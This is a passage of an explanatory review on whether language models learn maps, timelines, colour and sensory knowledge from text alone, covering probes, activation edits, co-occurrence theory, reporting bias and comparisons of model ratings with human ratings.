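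A better explanation may be that training a probe with thousands of weights favors whichever signal reduces its errors fastest. If the activations contain both country labels and a weaker signal for position, training will favor the labels, and the labels for European countries are useless to a probe trained without European places. The failure would then show that this probe relied on labels, but not whether the activations also contained a map it could have used. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did far better than chance on an easier test that left out one country at a time.

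Historical dates give a somewhat different result. Barenholtz divided historical figures into five periods by year of death and fitted the probe with one period left out at a time. R² was 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2, but negative for every static method. The language models' scores are low, but they suggest that the models' representation of chronology extends a little beyond the periods used to fit the probe.

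To test whether the activations encode location beyond country, Barenholtz removed everything in them that a linear formula could predict from the country. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of their variation, and the worldwide R² dropped to about zero. A new probe fitted to the remainder still ordered places within their countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2. The correlations in Pythia were nearly as high.

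Both figures are well above the 0.35 and 0.23 that the ordinary Llama-2 probe achieved. An ordinary probe minimizes total error, and since nearly all the variation is between countries, getting the order right within them reduces that error very little. So the earlier within-country scores, which made the language models look hardly better than static embeddings, understated what the activations contain. A correlation of 0.55 still explains only about 30 percent of the variation within countries, and large countries such as Russia and the United States contribute most to it.

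Static embeddings account for only part of this finer order. When Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could predict about places beyond their country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, whereas removing the same amount at random left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Llama-2 therefore seems to have information about where places lie within a country that averaged word embeddings lack. The entity vectors would be a stronger comparison, since GloVe vectors often don't identify which place a name refers to.

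The entity vectors also have an advantage. Wikipedia's editors decided which article each link should point to, so the place is already identified, whereas Llama-2 has to infer it from a few tokens. The places also come from Wikipedia, the source of the vectors' training text. Barenholtz acknowledges both points. He offers the entity vectors as proof that fixed associations can suffice once someone has identified the place, and does not claim that language models lack a map.

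Even order within countries could come from regional labels, such as Bavaria or Queensland, each with its own vocabulary. But as the regions get smaller, the difference between a set of labels and a map starts to disappear. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the model itself represents each place by its nearest points in a mesh of reference points at several scales, which would have much in common with both a set of labels and a map.

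Researchers can also find a geographic axis without fitting thousands of weights. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) took a few examples from each end of a scale, subtracted one group's embeddings from the other's, and ranked everything else along the resulting line. They report that this recovers meaningful spatial structure from commercial text-embedding models. So few examples give the method much less information about where each country lies, but a line running from one region's vocabulary to another's would also put places in a rough order.

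### Whether models use the information

Determining whether a model uses its geographic information requires experiments that alter its activations. Static embeddings can't show this because they produce no answers.

The standard example of a good test comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on only lists of moves and found that a probe could recover from its activations which squares were empty and which held black or white discs. They then altered the activations so that the probe decoded a different board, and the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that a linear probe was enough to recover the position.

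This is persuasive partly because the lists of moves never describe the board, so the network had to work out the position. The edit also had a specific, checkable effect, since changing one disc changes which moves are legal. Random damage would have made the predictions worse without making them correct for another board. The geographic equivalent would be to change the activations for Tokyo so that a probe reads the coordinates of Buenos Aires. If the model uses its map, it should then say that Tokyo is in Argentina, and perhaps that January is a summer month there.

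Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried part of this with two text-only models of under 2 billion parameters, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa. They trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then shifted Tokyo's activations in an earlier layer toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its answer. That answer also came from the added classifier, not from GPT-Neo's own text.

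Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo's own predictions, using sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of". Changing the activations so that the probe's output moved away from the city's true location reduced accuracy nearly to zero. Moving the output closer to the true location raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and the researchers suggest that GPT-Neo was already close to the best it could do. The large drop is hard to interpret because eighty steps in the direction that most increases the probe's error can carry the activations far outside their normal range, where the model might fail at any task. Random changes had no effect in the classifier experiment, which is evidence against this explanation, but the researchers do not report the same check for the model's own predictions.

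Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, made more controlled edits to Llama-2. They searched for directions in the activations that predict the number the model will give for a property such as a birth year, a population or a longitude, then shifted the activations step by step along each direction and recorded the answers. With these edits, the model gave the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902, birth years of 1929, 1957 and 1968. Across 100 people, the correlation between the size of the edit and the stated year was 0.84 in the 13-billion-parameter model. For longitude it was 0.55, so the answers still tended to move in the intended direction, but much less reliably.

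In the same model, moving along the direction for one property also shifted answers about properties the edit was not meant to change, with an average correlation of 0.58. Some overlap is reasonable, since a person born later will usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some directions partly encode larger or smaller numbers in general. If so, raising a place's stated longitude does not necessarily move it east on any map inside the model. A better test would check whether the model's answers about the place's neighbors, language and time zone change too.

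Gurnee and Tegmark set single neurons that track location to zero, one at a time, while Llama-2-7B read Wikipedia articles, and looked for the words it then predicted worst. For one neuron, many of these were the word "Europe". In a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the word's probability fell to about a seventh of what it had been. For another neuron, most were codes for tropical climates. These neurons clearly affect the model's predictions, at least in the ten worst cases they list for each. But continents and climate zones are coarse categories, so we would expect the same results from a model that uses regional labels.

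None of these tests shows whether a model relies on the layout of the world or on word statistics that resemble it. Activations that match real geography will also match those statistics to some degree, so an experiment that disturbs one match disturbs both. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) proposes adjusting the activations once to fit the world better and once to fit the word statistics better, then comparing how much each change improves the model's performance. This works only where the world and the word statistics disagree. Capitals would provide some suitable cases, since "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, Canberra.

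Williams adds that the measure of a model's performance should depend on how it was trained. GPT-Neo learned only to predict text, so it is fair to judge it by whether it assigns high probability to what people write, even when they are wrong. The case for judging a model by whether its answers are true is stronger if it was later trained on human judgments of its answers.

Researchers have also edited how models represent the positions of objects in a short description. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding a spatial direction to the activations can change where a model says an object is, for example from right to left. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports similar shifts after activation patching in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but describes the underlying representations as fragmented and only weakly involved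 in the model's decisions. Its best probes reached an R² of about 0.4. So models can use spatial information, but these results concern invented scenes and can't be assumed to hold for real places.

### Asking whether a point is land or water

The experiments described so far start from a place's name, but in 2025 a blogger started from coordinates. He asked a model whether each point on a grid covering the globe, usually with points two degrees apart, was over land or water. He then shaded each point according to the relative probabilities of the two answers. He asked about each point separately, so the map was never part of the model's input.

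The smallest model in the text-only Qwen 2.5 family, with half a billion parameters, answered "land" everywhere. The 7-billion-parameter model produced smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Australia belong, and larger models in the family produced more recognizable continents. The text-only Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters produced one of the best maps, about as sharp as multimodal GPT-4.1's, so sharp coastlines evidently don't require training on images. Further training could also make the map worse, as it did in a version of Qwen specialized for programming.

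These maps provide evidence that probes can't, because they consist of the model's own answers, with no fitting step that could supply the locations of the continents. However, the questions use numerical coordinates, and public databases list millions of these, so the model may have learned some answers from such lists.

Recalling individual entries can't produce these maps, because few texts say whether an arbitrary grid point is land or water. Recall should also produce isolated spots around well-known cities, whereas the smaller models drew broad, smooth shapes. But a model could fill in the gaps between memorized coordinates. Most published coordinates belong to places on land, so a model that answered "land" for any point close to many coordinates it had read would draw smooth continents, and the coastlines would get sharper as it remembered more. The result would be a real map in that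 it covers points the model never read about, but it could come from tables of coordinates, without descriptions of journeys, borders or seas.

Models have certainly memorized some coordinates. *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (Decoupes and Guille, 2026) tested 29 models by asking for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous French municipalities. The best, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, was off by 87 km on average, in a country about 1,000 km across. For places west of Greenwich, where longitudes are negative, some Mistral and Llama models gave roughly the right number but left out the minus sign. This put towns in Brittany about as far east of Greenwich as they really are west of it. A person could easily make this mistake when recalling a number, but would be very unlikely to make it when reading a position off a mental map.

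Memorized coordinates are less likely to explain the coarser geography. Louwerse and Zwaan recovered a rough map from newspapers, which would rarely have printed a city's latitude. The entity vectors reached an R² of 0.79 after training on links between articles and the words around those links, which seldom include coordinates. Ordinary prose therefore seems to be enough to put most places in roughly the right part of the world. Training a model on text with all coordinates removed would directly test whether sharp coastlines and errors under 100 km depend on memorization.

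## Why word statistics contain maps and circles

Static word embeddings place cities roughly where they belong on a map, and color names form a loop in a large text-embedding model, although neither was trained to produce a map or a color wheel. Karkada and colleagues trace these shapes to a property of text: how often two months or two places are mentioned near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in time or space. They prove that word embeddings learned from text with this property vary in waves over the calendar or the map. Plotting the two slowest waves against each other produces circles.

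### Pointwise mutual information

Counting how often two words occur together is a poor measure of how closely they are related, because a common word such as "the" occurs near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the count with what chance would give:

PMI(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) )

P(i) is the share of all words in the text that are word i, and P(i, j) is the share of all pairs of nearby words that are i and j. Suppose one word in 1,000 is "December" and one in 10,000 is "ski". If the two were unrelated, one nearby pair in 10 million would be these two words. If two pairs in 10 million are, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is log 2, or 0.69. A PMI of zero means the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often.

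Karkada and colleagues use a close substitute for PMI. They subtract P(i) · P(j) from P(i, j) and divide the result by the average of the two, which gives 0.67 in this example. This measure stays between −2 and 2, whereas PMI falls to minus infinity for words that never occur together.

These associations largely determine a static word embedding. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg showed that Word2Vec in effect fits its lists of numbers to PMI values. If you multiply two words' lists entry by entry and add up the products, the total approximates the association between the words. A vocabulary of 25,000 words has more than 300 million associations, too many for a few hundred numbers per word to reproduce. Training therefore keeps the broad patterns that account for most of the associations and loses the rest.

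### Translation symmetry and the four seasons

The theory's main assumption is translation symmetry, meaning the association between two words in a family, such as the months, depends only on the distance between them. January and February are therefore as strongly associated as June and July. The formula is P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance), where C usually falls as the distance grows.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a circle. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighboring season and 0.2 with the opposite season.

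| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The broad patterns in this table are its eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a set of four values, one per season, whose proportions stay the same when you multiply it by the table. One example is 1 for winter, 0 for spring, −1 for summer and 0 for autumn. Winter's row gives 1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8, spring's gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, summer's gives −0.8 and autumn's gives 0. The result is the original pattern times 0.8, so 0.8 is its eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. The table has four such patterns.

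| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Winter against summer | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Spring against autumn | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

We get the embedding by scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. Winter becomes (0.74, 0.63, 0, 0.22) and spring becomes (0.74, 0, 0.63, −0.22). Multiplying these lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.55 + 0 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.5, the association in the table.

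The 0.74 is the same for every season, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 put winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). These four points lie on a circle in calendar order. The alternating pattern raises winter and summer slightly and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. An embedding with only three numbers per word would drop this pattern first because it is the weakest.

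The winter–summer values 1, 0, −1, 0 are the cosine of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the spring–autumn values are the sine. The same thing happens with any number of evenly spaced points around a loop. Multiplying by the table replaces each value with a weighted sum in which points equally far to the left and right get equal weight, and cos(θ + δ) + cos(θ − δ) = 2 cos θ cos δ. The sum is therefore the same wave at a different height. For n points, a wave that completes k cycles around the loop has the eigenvalue

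λ = C(0) + C(1) cos(2πk/n) + C(2) cos(4πk/n) + …

with one term for each point on the loop. For the seasons and k = 1, this is 1 + 0 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. When association falls off smoothly with distance, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues. The strongest directions in the embedding then show a plain circle, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

### Months, years and states

Months in real text nearly fit the assumption that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, counted the months in 17 million words of Wikipedia and replaced each pair's association with the average for all pairs the same number of months apart. These averages explained 87 percent of the variation. In the resulting embedding, the typical step from one month to the next was 31°, compared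 with 30° for perfectly even spacing.

The circle of months is present in the word counts before any model has trained on them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of Wikipedia, took only the records for the 12 months, and plotted the two directions along which these varied most. The months formed a ring. A small network that compressed all 10,000 words into 1,000 numbers also arranged the months in a ring, but as the researchers gave it more numbers to use, the ring faded and each month got its own direction. So the shape depends partly on compression, because a network with fewer numbers than words can use them more efficiently when related words share directions.

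Years don't wrap around, so the two ends of each wave don't have to match. The slowest wave is low at one end of the timeline and high at the other. The next is high in the middle and falls toward both ends, or the reverse. Plotting these two waves against each other gives an open arc, like a horseshoe. Karkada and colleagues found this arc for the years 1700 to 2020, both in word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a text-only model from Google. The arc in the word embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their associations depend on more than distance in time.

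For places, distance is two-dimensional. Karkada and colleagues computed the patterns that would result if the association between any two of the 48 contiguous US states fell off exponentially with the distance between their centers. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, such as a gradient from one side of the country to the other. Similar patterns appeared in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from months because states are unevenly spaced, so the exact formulas don't apply. The researchers also chose the rate of decay and judged the match by eye, and they had to set aside Gemma's strongest pattern, which only separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

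*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes "phantom oscillations", wave patterns that this kind of analysis can produce from any data that vary smoothly over time or space. A wavy timeline in a model's activations therefore shows little more than that the model represents neighboring years similarly. The theory adds a reason for this similarity and predicts how strong each wave should be.

### How a probe gets coordinates out of waves

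A linear probe can only multiply activations by weights and add them up, yet it recovers latitude, which runs in a straight line from south to north. It can do this because waves add up to a straight line. For a coordinate x that runs from −1 to 1,

x = (2/π) · (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

A probe reaches an R² of 0.61 with only the first wave, 0.76 with two, 0.83 with three and 0.94 with ten. Karkada and colleagues prove that doubling the number of dimensions the probe can use roughly halves its squared error. On a two-dimensional map, halving the error takes about four times as many dimensions. On an open-ended timeline, the slowest wave is already close to a straight line, which makes probing easier.

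This explains why Gurnee and Tegmark could read coordinates out of Llama-2 so easily, and why Barenholtz got a weaker version of the result from static embeddings. If nearby places have similar associations, a probe can assemble coordinates from the slow waves even if the network never computed a latitude. This may also help explain why Barenholtz's probes failed on continents left out of the probes' training, since a sum of waves fitted to a straight line over one range can depart from that line outside it.

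But much of what those probes recovered was which country a place is in, and a smooth decline with distance doesn't by itself group places into countries. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the theory to nested categories. They assume that the association between two words depends on the number of steps between them in a family tree of concepts, where "bird" is one step below "animal". The strongest patterns then separate the biggest branches, such as plants from animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish. They found this order in word embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to choose its next word. Place names probably combine the two structures, because neighboring towns share rivers and roads, and all the towns in a country share its language, laws and currency.

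### Removing every link between the months

The months still formed a circle in the correct order after Karkada and colleagues deleted the associations among them. In a table of 25,000 words, they set every association between two months to the chance level, so that January had no more connection to February than to July. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word, and the dot products of the months' embeddings were close to the deleted values.

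The information was still present in the months' associations with other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often near "August". Two months that were no longer associated with each other still had similar associations with thousands of such words. In a smaller test, adding just ten seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, was not. The length of the embedding also matters, because one with as many numbers as there are words could reproduce the deleted values exactly, whereas one with 1,000 numbers has room mainly for patterns that many words share.

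Karkada and colleagues explain this with a latent variable, a quantity that affects the words without appearing in the text itself. Here it is the time of year, t. Each word i has a favorite time tᵢ, and its probability of occurring rises and falls around that time:

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is positive near the favorite time, negative far from it and zero on average. Suppose that in the winter half of the year "ski" and "December" each occur at 1.5 times their average rate, and in the summer half at 0.5 times. If the words otherwise occur independently, they appear together at (1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5)/2 = 1.25 times the chance rate. For "ski" and "beach", which has the opposite rhythm, the figure is (1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5)/2 = 0.75. In general the ratio depends only on the gap between the two words' favorite times, so translation symmetry follows from the model and no longer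 has to be assumed.

By this argument, the circle is hard to remove because every seasonal word adds to the seasonal pattern, so the pattern's eigenvalue grows with the number of such words. Deleting the links among the 12 months changes only 144 entries in the table, however large the vocabulary is. With enough seasonal words, this hardly affects the strongest patterns.

So mentions of snow, exams and harvests are enough to recover the order of the months, even if a text never states that February follows January. However, the experiment edited a table of counts, so a stronger test would be to train a large language model on text in which no two months appear together.

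### From word embeddings to large models

The proofs apply only to static word embeddings, and even there the theory fits imperfectly. One of its simplifying assumptions fails on real text, and it predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. The predicted shapes also appear in large models, which the proofs don't cover. Other studies give some reason to expect this, because they found that language models learn which pairs of words go together before they learn more complex regularities.

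The night sky was an unusually good test of the theory because one team found the shape and another then used the theory to predict some of its details. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in sentences such as "in star atlases X lies close to". In six of them, a linear probe could predict the positions on the celestial sphere of objects it had not been fitted to. At the best layers, the probe's median error was 12° to 21°, roughly the radius of a constellation. The pattern was much weaker when the sentences concerned an object's age, name or temperature. Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether word co-occurrence could explain the sphere.

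Storan and colleagues extended the theory from loops and lines to other symmetries, including the rotations of a sphere. If the association between two stars depends only on the angle between them, the embedding should contain the waves that fit on a sphere. The three that vary most slowly across it are a point's three coordinates, which is why the plot looks like a globe. The theory also predicts a group of five waves that vary faster, then a group of seven that vary faster still. Storan and colleagues reanalyzed the published activations and found these groups in the predicted order in five of the seven models.

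The researchers then looked for the same structure in text. They found it in four astronomy books totaling 131,000 words, though it was less sharp than in the models. They had picked these four from 24 books because stars close together in the sky tended to occur together in them, so the result shows only that some writing contains the map, and most writing about astronomy may not. A general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long showed no sign of it, probably because words like "Orion" and "Mercury" usually refer to other things there.

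It is unclear what the models use this sphere for. When asked for coordinates and allowed to reason first, one of them located more than 70 percent of the objects to within 1°. The sphere is typically off by 12° or more, so it can't be the source of those answers.

The theory also doesn't account for context. A static embedding misplaces "May" on the circle of months because it combines the month with the verb "may". Gemma 2 2B makes a similar error when given the word alone, but when the sentence makes clear that "May" means the month, the word's representation moves to its correct place on the circle through the model's layers.

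Maps can also arise without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another, for example that Seattle is northwest of Denver. They used 1,000 cities and showed each pair only once, so no city appeared with its neighbors more often than with other cities. A probe still recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers removed the directions the probe had found in the network's internal representations, the network's accuracy fell from 98 to 22 percent. When they kept only those directions, it was still 93 percent. The network learned a map because the task required one. Text contains many statements about direction and distance, so a large language model could have learned its map this way, from co-occurrence, or from both.

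Applying the theory to hue goes a further step beyond the evidence. Karkada and colleagues describe the color circle as a form of perceptual grounding, but they tested months, years and states and did not measure whether color words have the required symmetry. The theory could explain perceptual structure, in this case the order of the hues, but not what connects the word "orange" to anything orange.

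### Reporting bias

Everything so far depends on people writing about the property, if only indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), gave the name "reporting bias" to the mismatch between how common things are and how often people write about them. People leave out what everyone knows and write more about what is unusual or matters to them. In about a trillion words from the web, "murdered" occurred almost four times as often as "breathed". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile.

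PMI corrects for part of this by dividing by how common each word is, so it doesn't matter that people rarely mention spleens. It can't correct for bias in how people combine words. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books, so a model that learned the colors of fruit from adjacent words would link bananas with green. The phrase "yellow banana" is less common because a writer who mentions a ripe banana has no reason to give its color.

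Some unstated facts can be inferred from text. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only if dropped glasses usually break, and that "both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs. But they also list knowledge that people acquire before they can talk and almost never put into words, such as that a solid object keeps its shape and can't be in two places at once. Seasons and cities are easier to learn about from text because the use of thousands of words varies with them.

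More text of the same kind does not necessarily fill such gaps. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only about 0.1 percent of the captions in a collection of two billion images describe a spatial relation such as "left of". Larger models and more captions did not solve the problem, but asking annotators to describe what people normally leave out helped. The models they tested were trained on images and captions, so the result is only a parallel to the text-only case.

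### Trace of the world or word associations

These results may mean that structure in the world leaves a recoverable trace in text. Barenholtz favors a more modest reading, in which much of what probes decode is only a record of which words go together. Both can be true, because the first explains where the structure comes from and the second describes its form in the model. In the latent-variable argument, word associations form a circle because the seasons are cyclical. Cold weather leads people to write "ski" near "December", and the embedding recovers the calendar from such associations, although it contains nothing else.

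A map or circle in a model doesn't by itself show that the model has learned more than word statistics. Storan and colleagues found that the chords in Bach's chorales form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, for the same mathematical reason that the months form a ring. If a series of novels mentioned neighboring towns of an invented country together, an embedding trained on them should contain a map of that country too, because the mathematics doesn't require the places to be real.

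Cases where associations and facts disagree are more informative. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked text-only models for the usual color of 198 objects that mostly come in one color, such as carrots and spinach. The color word that most often comes right before the object's name in books was correct 44 percent of the time, and RoBERTa did no better, at 43 percent. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM reached 82 and 81 percent after seeing five examples. As the models grew, their answers came to match people's judgments more closely than they matched the word counts from books.

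This rules out the simplest version of the associations reading, in which a model repeats whichever words most often appear side by side, but the model could still be using richer associations. Liu and colleagues note that a large model may have learned an object's color from longer passages, or learned that a sentence beginning "most bananas" calls for a different color than one about a particular banana.

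## Asking models to rate sights, sounds, smells and movements

Psychologists often study perception by asking people for ratings, such as how alike two colors look or how strongly the word "lemon" brings a taste to mind. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and correlate its answers with people's. Unlike a probe, this method works on commercial models whose activations aren't public, and it tests whether a model can apply what it has learned. But a model may answer poorly because it mishandles the rating scale, or well because its training text included writing about perception.

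### Similarity judgments in six domains

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked two text-only models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the multimodal GPT-4 to rate the similarity of two stimuli from 0 to 1. The prompts described the stimuli in writing, since none of the models could hear a tone or taste sugar. Each prompt also included three example pairs with human ratings. The table shows the highest correlation with people's judgments in each domain. Timbre is the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note.

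| Domain | Description in the prompt | Correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Frequency in hertz | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | Decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Color | Hex code | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | Phonetic symbol | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | Name of the flavor | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | Name of the instrument | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The researchers then turned the ratings into maps in which similar stimuli lie close together. The colors formed the color wheel. Musical notes formed a spiral that completes one turn per octave, with each note directly above the same note an octave lower. Consonants grouped by where in the mouth a speaker forms them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such maps are controversial, because the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments break rules that any distance must obey. This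 objection does not affect the correlations.

Marjieh and colleagues collected the human ratings for pitch and consonants themselves, so the models can't have memorized them. They also measured how well people agree, and found that ratings from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. They conclude that GPT-4 is on par with people, which is too generous for consonants. GPT-4's 0.57 is its correlation with the average of all participants, which is less noisy than the two half-groups compared in the 0.46. A perfect predictor would correlate with the full average at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, depending on how the 0.46 was calculated.

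### What the prompt gives away

Correlations were high only in the three domains whose prompts contained numbers. In the loudness prompt, the eight tones ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels. The example pairs differed by 1.5, 1 and 0 decibels, and their human ratings were 0.35, 0.51 and 1. A model could continue this pattern by subtraction without any information about what a decibel is, so the correlation of 0.89 for loudness is very weak evidence of what models learn about hearing.

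Color similarity is nearly as easy to predict from the hex codes alone. If the codes are treated as points in space, the three example pairs are about 68, 204 and 402 units apart, and people rated their similarity 0.76, 0.45 and 0.02. The ratings fall almost in a straight line as the distance grows. The codes may also be enough to reproduce the color wheel, since vivid colors plotted by their codes form a closed loop from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. A model's ratings would be evidence that it has information about how colors look only if they matched people's ratings better than these distances do.

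Pitch is better evidence. The models' similarity ratings jumped at exactly 12 semitones, as people's do. That interval is an octave, a doubling of frequency, and Western listeners hear notes an octave apart as especially alike. Nothing in the prompt hinted at this. The example pairs were 4, 9 and 15 semitones apart, with ratings of 0.74, 0.46 and 0.20, so a model that merely continued the pattern would rate notes an octave apart as fairly dissimilar. The spiral already appears in the ratings of GPT-3, which is text-only. The models must have learned about octaves in training, probably quite directly, since music textbooks state the similarity outright and notes an octave apart have the same letter name.

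A color-naming test also produced answers that the codes alone can't explain. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the hex codes of 330 color chips and asked in Russian for the best name for each. GPT-4 divided the blues between these two words, as Russian speakers do, but its boundary was somewhat off. It most often chose *goluboy* for 33 chips and *siniy* for 18, while Russian speakers most often chose *goluboy* for 26 and *siniy* for 29.

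The low correlations for taste and timbre are in some ways more impressive than the high ones, because a model can't calculate similarity from names. For taste, GPT-3.5 had to draw on what people have written about substances such as quinine and artificial sweetener, although some names overlap, such as "salt" and "salt-sugar". Verbal knowledge can even mislead a model about timbre. In the example ratings, cello and flute scored 0.56 and flute and clarinet only 0.27, although flute and clarinet are both woodwinds.

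### Rating how people experience words

The largest studies use words instead of pairs of stimuli. Sensorimotor norms are people's ratings of how strongly they experience a word's meaning through each sense and each part of the body. The best-known set, the Lancaster norms, contains ratings of about 40,000 English words by 3,500 people. The ratings range from 0 (no experience) to 5 (strong experience) for each of six senses and five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, the perception of states inside the body, such as hunger.

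In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared four models' ratings of 4,442 words with people's ratings. The paper is the journal version of the 2023 study that compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Besides the 11 Lancaster dimensions, it covers seven non-sensorimotor ones from another collection, the Glasgow norms, such as how exciting, pleasant or concrete a word's meaning is. For each dimension, the researchers correlated the ratings from every run of a model with those of individual people, and individual people's ratings with one another. The table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agree among themselves.

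| Dimensions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the two Google models, PaLM is text-only and Gemini is multimodal. Xu and colleagues conclude that models can learn non-sensorimotor features well from language alone, but learn sensory features poorly and motor features even more poorly. They suggest that motor features may be hardest to learn because people rarely describe movements in detail, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

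GPT-4's result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the test favors typical answers. An answer close to the average of many people's answers usually matches any one person's better than another individual's does. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for something like that average. When they used the original wording, "to what extent do you experience", the model replied that it had no body, so they asked about "human beings" instead.

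The models may have done poorly on the motor ratings partly because people saw a picture of the five body regions, whereas the models got a description in words. The sensory results also depend on how the ratings are compared. Xu and colleagues combined each word's ratings in each domain into a profile and checked which words had similar profiles. On this test, the two OpenAI models did only slightly worse on sensory profiles than on non-sensorimotor ones, but much worse on motor profiles. The two Google models did much worse on both sensory and motor profiles than on non-sensorimotor ones.

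### Whether training on images explains the gain

To test whether training on images made GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5, Xu and colleagues correlated people's ratings on each dimension with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability (how easily a word calls up a mental image) and 0.01 for taste. If images helped, GPT-4 should have improved most on the dimensions most closely correlated with sight. It did, and the correlation with sight explained 70 percent of the variation in improvement across the 18 dimensions. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM, the figure was 26 percent.

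This pattern fits the idea that images help, but each comparison involves only one pair of models, which also differ in size, training text and later tuning. GPT-3.5 may simply have started lowest on the dimensions related to sight. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 gave words an average touch rating of 3.97 out of 5, compared with 1.21 from people. It rated touch as the strongest sense for 41 percent of words, compared with 2.5 percent for people. A model that rates nearly everything as strongly tactile is probably misusing the scale, and it could improve a great deal without any images.

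Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which was trained on more kinds of data than GPT-4, including audio. The table shows how well each model's ratings correlate with human ratings for 3,611 words. The last column shows how well the average ratings of two groups of ten people agree.

| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
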